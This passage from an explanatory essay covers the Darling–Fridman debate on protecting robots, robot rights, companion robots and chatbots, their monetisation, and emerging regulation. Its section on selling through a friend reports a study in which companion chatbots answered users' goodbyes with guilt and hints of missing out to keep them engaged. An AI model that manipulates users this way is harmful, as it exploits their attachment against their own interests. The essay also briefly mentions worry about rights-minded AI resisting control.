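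Within six years, companies and lawmakers had taken up the far-future question. In January 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a constitution for its model Claude, in which it wrote that it was unsure whether Claude is a moral patient, meaning a being whose interests count morally. Grawitch (2026), in *What Do We Owe a Maybe-Conscious AI?*, reports that the company has since adopted a policy against needless cruelty to Claude. The DeepMind co-founder Suleyman (2026), in *A warning about 'model welfare'*, objects that a system trained to think it may have rights could be impossible to control. Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, argue that current neural networks are unlikely to be conscious, and that any consciousness they did have would be the wrong kind for personhood. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) reports that lawmakers in 12 American states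 have introduced bills since 2022 to rule out legal personhood for AI, and that Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have enacted them. Idaho's law denies personhood to both animals and AI. Its sponsor warned of orangutans with legal rights and brothels staffed by robots, according to Liebman (2026), in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*. Such laws would not necessarily prevent the protection Darling had in mind, since cruelty laws protect animals without making them persons. But nearly all of this debate is about what AI systems are, as Fridman expected, rather than how attached people are to them.

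### Objections to the analogy and to robot rights

Johnson and Verdicchio's main objection is that robots, unlike animals, do not suffer. They also hold that robots never will, except metaphorically. Danaher replies that they assert this without arguing for it. He thinks behavior is the best evidence of another creature's feelings, because nobody can observe them directly, and that a robot that consistently behaved like a sentient animal should get the same moral consideration. Shane's squirrel shows how hard it would be to apply his test to a machine that can imitate almost anything. But Danaher also requires that none of the robot's other behavior count against its being sentient, and a model that will describe life as a squirrel on request would presumably fail that requirement.

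Darling does not need Danaher's reply, because she agrees that today's robots don't suffer. The objection is a strong argument against robot rights, but all it shows about protecting robots is that the reasons must lie in the effects on people. Johnson and Verdicchio answer that if cruelty to humanlike robots turned out to make people crueler, lawmakers could restrict how companies design robots, for instance by banning displays of pain, and leave owners free to do as they like. Dogs can't be redesigned in this way. Danaher doubts that it would work for robots, because people identify with almost anything that seems to act on its own. Wieringa and colleagues give him some support, since they found no evidence that simulated emotions affect how much pain people attribute to a robot.

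The computer scientist Joanna Bryson thinks people should regard robots as tools and has argued for calling them slaves. Birhane and van Dijk (2020) explain in *Robot Rights?* that she thinks human well-being should come first and concern for robots must not distract from it. Darling answers that people can't keep this attitude up. She told Freethink that she once showed a robotic baby seal to colleagues who design such machines, and they cooed over it like everyone else. Their reaction is a good reason not to rely on telling people that a robot is only a machine. But it doesn't refute Bryson's moral claim, since people can be fond of a tool without owing it anything.

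Birhane and van Dijk share Bryson's priority but reject the word "slave", because only someone who has already imagined the robot as human can think of enslaving it. In their view, robots are not the kind of thing that can be granted or denied rights. They regard the whole debate as a first-world concern that distracts from biased systems, exploited workers and lost privacy. Darling can reply that she works on such harms too. In the 2020 interview she worries about companies using personal data to target poor people with bad loans. This defends her own record, but the objection is about how ethicists and legislators use their limited time.

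Birhane and van Dijk are two of the firmest opponents of robot rights, but part of their reasoning is very close to Darling's case for protecting robots. They compare robot abuse with Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which people believed they were giving painful electric shocks to a man who was really an actor. The actor was unharmed, but some participants were badly shaken by what they thought they had done. Similarly, Birhane and van Dijk write, a mistreated robot is not a victim, but the person who mistreats it might be, and so might a society in which this becomes normal. They allow that society may have reasons to reject such behavior.

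Zuckerman reports that Tim Davies, an audience member at the Berkman Center, objected that Darling was doing virtue ethics, which judges people's character, whereas the law generally forbids acts because of their consequences. Davies suggested that she talk about simulation instead, since the law sometimes forbids simulated harm, such as simulated images of child abuse. American law supports this argument less than he hoped. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on computer-generated images of this kind, partly because the government had shown only a remote connection between them and the abuse of real children. The decision would not settle a case about robots, because kicking a robot is not speech, but it shows how a court may react when a legislature can only guess at the harm.

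Darling could have drawn a better answer from a question she raised in the same talk. She asked whether abusing a robot is a way of abusing a person who loves it, particularly a child or an old person who may not be able to tell it from a living animal. That person's distress is a consequence of the abuse, and a law could aim to prevent it without judging anyone's character. Such a law would be much narrower than one modeled on animal cruelty laws. It might cover a man who smashes a robotic seal in front of the dementia patient who strokes it every day, but it would not stop him from smashing his own in an empty garage.

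## Fridman's hope for bonds with machines and Darling's reservations

Fridman would like many more people to have a machine they would miss. In 2020 he told Darling on the Lex Fridman Podcast that everyone is deeply lonely, including people in happy relationships, and that most have got used to never being close to anyone. He argued that friends and family can't fully meet the need for closeness because they don't have the patience to listen while someone works out who they are. He thought a machine might meet it, and could do so without interfering with people's existing relationships.

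Fridman called universal loneliness a hypothesis, and it seems hard to test, since he counts even contented couples as lonely. But his case requires only that many people want more attention than anyone around them can give. Darling was sympathetic, remarking that people constantly worry about robots replacing a partner and rarely ask what a robot could do for someone who has nobody. When she returned to the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2022, she said marriage is hard partly because people expect a spouse to be best friend, lover, co-parent and roommate all at once.

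### A companion in every home

In Huberman Lab's *Dr. Lex Fridman*, a 2021 interview with the neurobiologist Andrew Huberman, Fridman said he wanted to build a robot for every home. It would be one of the family, as a dog is, but could also talk and understand why its owner was excited or upset. He wanted it to remember time spent together, not wash the dishes. A refrigerator, for example, could recall the nights when its heartbroken owner came down to eat ice cream. He said machine learning could not yet do this. In 2024, OpenAI gave ChatGPT a memory of earlier conversations, so that obstacle is much smaller now.

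Fridman also thought a companion should be able to refuse requests and even leave, because people don't form deep relationships with servants. He didn't think it needed a body, since a voice and the ability to listen were "enough for loneliness". The companions that have since spread and done well commercially are mostly chatbots.

Fridman's confidence came largely from his own reactions to robots. Meeting Spot in person was "a transformational moment", he told Darling, and he immediately treated it like his best friend. By 2021 he had written software that let legged robots show affection like a dog, but he and Boston Dynamics had parted ways over the project. The company sold robots for dangerous industrial sites and wanted to keep them away from people.

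Fridman even defended Clippy. He admitted it was a horrible attempt but called it the greatest assistant anyone had built, because Microsoft had been brave enough to give it a personality. Darling promised to be slightly less hard on it.

Fridman experimented more deliberately with his seven or eight Roombas. After seeing a video of something similar, he programmed some of them to scream and moan when he kicked or touched them. He told Huberman that they felt human to him almost immediately. He had meant to film them, but it seemed too cruel. In 2022 he told Darling that the scream was a random recording from the internet and that timing mattered most, because a one-second delay spoiled the effect. He felt like a bad person when he got the timing roughly right.

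Fridman attributes his response to the robots' display of pain, but he was also kicking them. Wieringa and colleagues found that seeing someone harm a robot is enough to make people think it has more capacity for pain, so Fridman's test can't separate the effect of the display from that of the kicking. He told Darling that a bond formed this way could help sell people products they don't want.

### A husband or a pet

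Darling had no doubt that people could fall in love with a robot. Fridman asked how hard it would be to build one that could replace a husband, with the mystery and tension of a romance. She expected that within five or ten years robots would at best offer something closer to what pets offer. He brought up *Her*, a film about a man who falls in love with an operating system, and suggested that a machine might make a better husband. She said it might be better in some ways but thought it would still be a different kind of relationship. She found the idea boring, as she did other copies of people.

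Her forecast still looks right for robots, but within about five years it no longer fit chatbots. In *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), Pataranutaporn and colleagues at MIT analyzed 1,506 posts from an online forum with more than 27,000 members who have AI partners. Some members wore wedding rings. This doesn't refute her claim that such relationships differ from human ones, and people may choose them for that difference. But she had expected most people to want something other than a romance, and companies have found many customers who want one.

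### Who would build them

The two disagreed most sharply about the large technology companies. Darling said she could "pretty much guarantee" that they would make assistants that people would bond with, though she had no inside knowledge. She had recently learned that Amazon had a whole team working on Alexa's personality, which was different for each country and included details such as her favorite beer.

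Fridman completely disagreed. He knew people at these companies, and he said they were afraid of the idea because they couldn't see how to make money from it. In his view, Amazon wanted customers hooked on the services they ordered through Alexa, and a customer who bonds with the device has more ways to be disappointed by it. In 2022 he said more bluntly, "They don't have the guts." He argued that a company whose assistant befriended heartbroken teenagers would take on responsibility for what happened to them, and its public relations department would never allow it. He expected a startup to build such an assistant instead. Darling suspected that the big companies had simply lacked the technology, and said it might not be bad if they took their time.

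Fridman was right that startups would go first. Replika and Character.AI built the early market for companion chatbots. But the fear did not last, and in July 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI released Ani, a flirtatious animated companion, to paying subscribers. Neither speaker foresaw that people would also bond with general assistants that were not sold as friends. Pataranutaporn and colleagues found that more of the forum's members had drifted into their relationships while using a chatbot for something else than had sought one out.

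Physical companions have done much worse. Darling thought that Jibo and Anki had designed their robots beautifully, but that science fiction had led customers to expect Rosie, the robot maid from *The Jetsons*. Even a robot that barely met people's minimum expectations took enormous work to build. She also agreed with Fridman that nobody had found a use that would persuade large numbers of people to buy a companion robot. She compared the robots to the Palm Pilot, an early handheld organizer whose benefits people didn't see until they owned one, and noted that many Jibo owners had become very attached to theirs.

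That explanation fits Jibo, which cost $899, better than Anki. Anki had sold about 1.5 million robots when it closed in 2019 after a funding deal fell through, so it had customers, but their purchases didn't bring in enough to keep it running. A company in that position has a strong reason to charge a monthly fee.

### How a bond becomes a source of income

Darling's worry starts with that fee. People grow attached to a machine that needs data to work, and they supply the data because the benefit is immediate. Darling herself lets Alexa track which diapers her family uses because it makes reordering easy, so she has no reason to ask a lawmaker to intervene. The company then knows what its customers like and can estimate how much they would pay to keep the machine. It can raise the price or use their trust to sell them other things.

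Darling's example of the first was Sony's robot dog, Aibo. Sony (2018) announced the current model's American release that year at $2,899.99, including three years of a cloud service. The service stores the dog's experiences and lets its personality develop. Sony's (2024) terms for a later edition require owners to pay any fees after the first three years and allow Sony to discontinue the service at any time. The American price is now more than $3,000, according to CP24's *Sony discontinues Japan sales of robot puppy 'aibo'* (2026). Darling, who owns an Aibo, said in 2022 that the subscription cost about $300 a year. At that rate, keeping the dog for ten years adds about $2,100 to the purchase price.

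Darling thinks it is fair to charge for running Aibo's cloud service, but she asked whether a company could set the fee by how much owners love the robot dog. Fridman replied that this is true of anything people love, and Darling conceded that people also spend thousands of dollars on veterinary care to keep real dogs alive. But an Aibo owner who stops paying loses part of what made the dog hers, and she can't switch providers as she could change vets, because only Sony can provide the service.

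Sony does not seem to have exploited this in Japan. IBTimes UK's *The robo-companionship of Sony's Aibo dog requires an expensive cloud subscription service* reported that at launch the robot cost 198,000 yen and the service cost either 90,000 yen for three years or 2,980 yen a month. In 2024, Notebookcheck listed a special edition at 272,800 yen, with service fees of 99,000 and 3,278 yen. Both fees are exactly 10% higher, the rate of Japan's consumption tax, so the underlying charge had probably not changed in six years. The robot's pre-tax price had risen by about a quarter, but buyers pay that before they have any bond to exploit. Aibo shows that a company able to do what Darling described may hold back.

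### Selling through a friend

Darling and her MIT colleague Daniella DiPaola addressed the second danger, persuasion, in *LuLaRobot: Consumer Protection in the Face of Automated Social Marketing*, which they wrote for the We Robot conference in 2022. A table in the draft compares social robots with traditional media, in-person selling, targeted advertisements and influencers (people paid to promote products to their online followers). A salesperson can charm customers but can't talk to a million of them or record everything they say, while a targeted advertisement can reach that many people but can't befriend them. A social robot could do all of this and also have a body, a combination Darling called "this really potent cocktail". Most of the argument applies to chatbots too.

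The danger is greater when people forget who controls the machine. In one study, DiPaola, Darling and others asked children who had used social robots whether a robot should be allowed to advertise to them in casual conversation or should have to make clear that the advertisement came from a company. Most preferred casual conversation. Some said the robot knew them better than the company did, so it would only suggest things they liked.

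Darling suspects that adults make the same mistake. She pointed out that the Google engineer who believed LaMDA was sentient worried that Google might be mistreating it, not that it might mistreat people. She refused to call him naive, since even people who build robots respond to them as if they were alive.

Fridman's remedy was that users should own their data, see what the company does with it, and be able to delete everything with one click. He thought the company should charge for the companion, perhaps $10 or $20, and keep advertisers from influencing what it recommends. He told Huberman that being free to leave would make people stay, and compared this to easy divorce making for happy marriages.

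Darling welcomed the idea but doubted it would be enough. Companies combine data from many people, so someone who shares nothing can still be a target because of what others shared. A woman who worked in advertising analytics had told her that three unrelated questions were enough to guess which menstrual product someone used. Fridman assumed that a good companion would discover what its user wanted, but Darling worried about companies changing what people want. Consent is even weaker protection for children. *Knowledge Isn't Power* (2025), on informed consent and social robots, warns that long contact can leave a child believing in a friendship that the robot cannot have. Charging users removes the need for advertising, but a company could raise a recurring charge once its customers were attached, which was the risk Darling saw in Aibo's subscription.

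Evidence from companion apps now supports her. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas and colleagues examined 1,200 real goodbyes on popular apps. In more than a third, the chatbot replied with a tactic such as making the user feel guilty or hinting at something the user would miss. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, people who received such replies stayed engaged after saying goodbye for up to 14 times as long as people who received ordinary ones. They stayed out of curiosity and anger rather than enjoyment.

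In 2020 Darling said that not all companies that hire ethicists and set up ethics boards are trying to whitewash themselves, a view she called controversial in her circles. She said many want to know the right answer and are looking for help. Fridman agreed, and described how a team that only wants people to keep talking can cause harm without meaning to. But Darling also said that companies act in their own interests and know much more than their customers do. Well-meaning staff can make a product kinder, but they will find it hard to remove a feature that earns money.

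### Whether companions relieve loneliness

The evidence for Fridman's hope is good over short periods. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to a companion chatbot reduced people's loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching videos. The benefit recurred in a further, week-long study. Feeling heard explained much of the benefit, as Fridman would have predicted.

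Robots have a longer record with old people. Robinson and colleagues (2013) assigned 40 residents of a New Zealand care home either to sessions with Paro, the robotic baby seal, or to the home's usual activities. Over 12 weeks, loneliness fell in the Paro group compared with the others. In a much larger Australian trial, Moyle and colleagues (2017) gave 415 people with dementia, in 28 care homes, either Paro, the same seal with its robotic features switched off, or usual care. Paro did better than usual care on mood and on one measure of agitation, but it beat the switched-off seal only at getting people to look at it and talk to it. Much of the comfort may come from having something soft to hold, which a chatbot can't offer.

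Fridman's other claim, that machines need not displace people, is less secure. Guingrich and Graziano found no significant overall effect on relationships after people used a companion chatbot for three weeks. Fang and colleagues (2025), from MIT and OpenAI, followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. They assigned participants to use text or one of two voices, and to have different kinds of conversation. In every group, people who used it more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people. The researchers did not control how much anyone used it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use rather than resulted from it. Either explanation is a problem for Fridman, because the people he most wants to help would be most likely to overuse the product.

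Professionals who work with vulnerable children share this concern. In focus groups for *Designing Social Robots for Inclusive Child Wellbeing Assessment* (2026), they warned that children trust robots easily and that those with poor connections to adults are most at risk of becoming attached. Fridman's plan would encourage another form of dependence. Laestadius and colleagues (2022) studied 582 forum posts by Replika users and found that some felt obliged to look after the chatbot's apparent emotional needs. A companion that can complain of neglect or threaten to leave may feel more like a friend, but it gives its owner more reason to worry about it.

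### When the company ends the relationship

Fridman wanted users to be able to leave, but they have had more trouble with companies abandoning them. In December 2024 Embodied, the maker of Moxie, a $799 robot for children, announced that it was closing and that the robots would stop working without its servers. Parents had to explain this to children who thought of Moxie as a friend. The company later released software that lets owners run the robot from a computer at home. Darling had said in 2022 that a self-contained robot with no subscription seemed almost old-fashioned, but what happened with Moxie is a good reason to build one.

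A companion can also change without disappearing. In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop collecting Italian users' data, partly because minors were receiving inappropriate messages. The company apparently responded by ending erotic conversation for everyone overnight (DiPaola and Calo, 2023, *Socio-Digital Vulnerability*). After an outcry it restored the feature for existing users. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, a model many users had grown fond of. It brought the model back within days, but only for paying customers, perhaps just to cover its costs, and retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026.

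Sony has been more careful. In June 2026 it announced that it would stop selling Aibo in Japan but promised to keep providing repairs, parts and the cloud service. Kyodo News' *Sony to end sales of aibo dog robot in Japan* (2026) reports that the decision resulted from a business review. Even so, one Japanese fan quoted by CP24 had been in a daze since seeing the announcement.

### What the law covers

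Lawmakers have begun to regulate companion chatbots, but mostly to deal with other dangers. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires companies to respond to signs of suicidal thinking and to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a person. California's, in force since January 2026, has similar rules. When a company knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. An earlier draft of California's law would also have stopped companies from using unpredictable rewards to keep people talking, but legislators removed that rule.

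European law comes closer to addressing Darling's concern. Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that manipulate people, or exploit weaknesses such as age or disability, in ways that cause significant harm. The ban probably doesn't cover a subscription overpriced by a few dollars. In the United States, consumer protection law may be more useful. Hartzog (2015) argued that the Federal Trade Commission could protect consumers from robots through a light but steady response. In September 2025 the commission ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and Character.AI, to explain how they test their companion chatbots and make money from users' engagement.

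The reminders in New York and California would have done little for the children in DiPaola and Darling's study. The children already knew they were talking to a robot but had not understood that it worked for a company.
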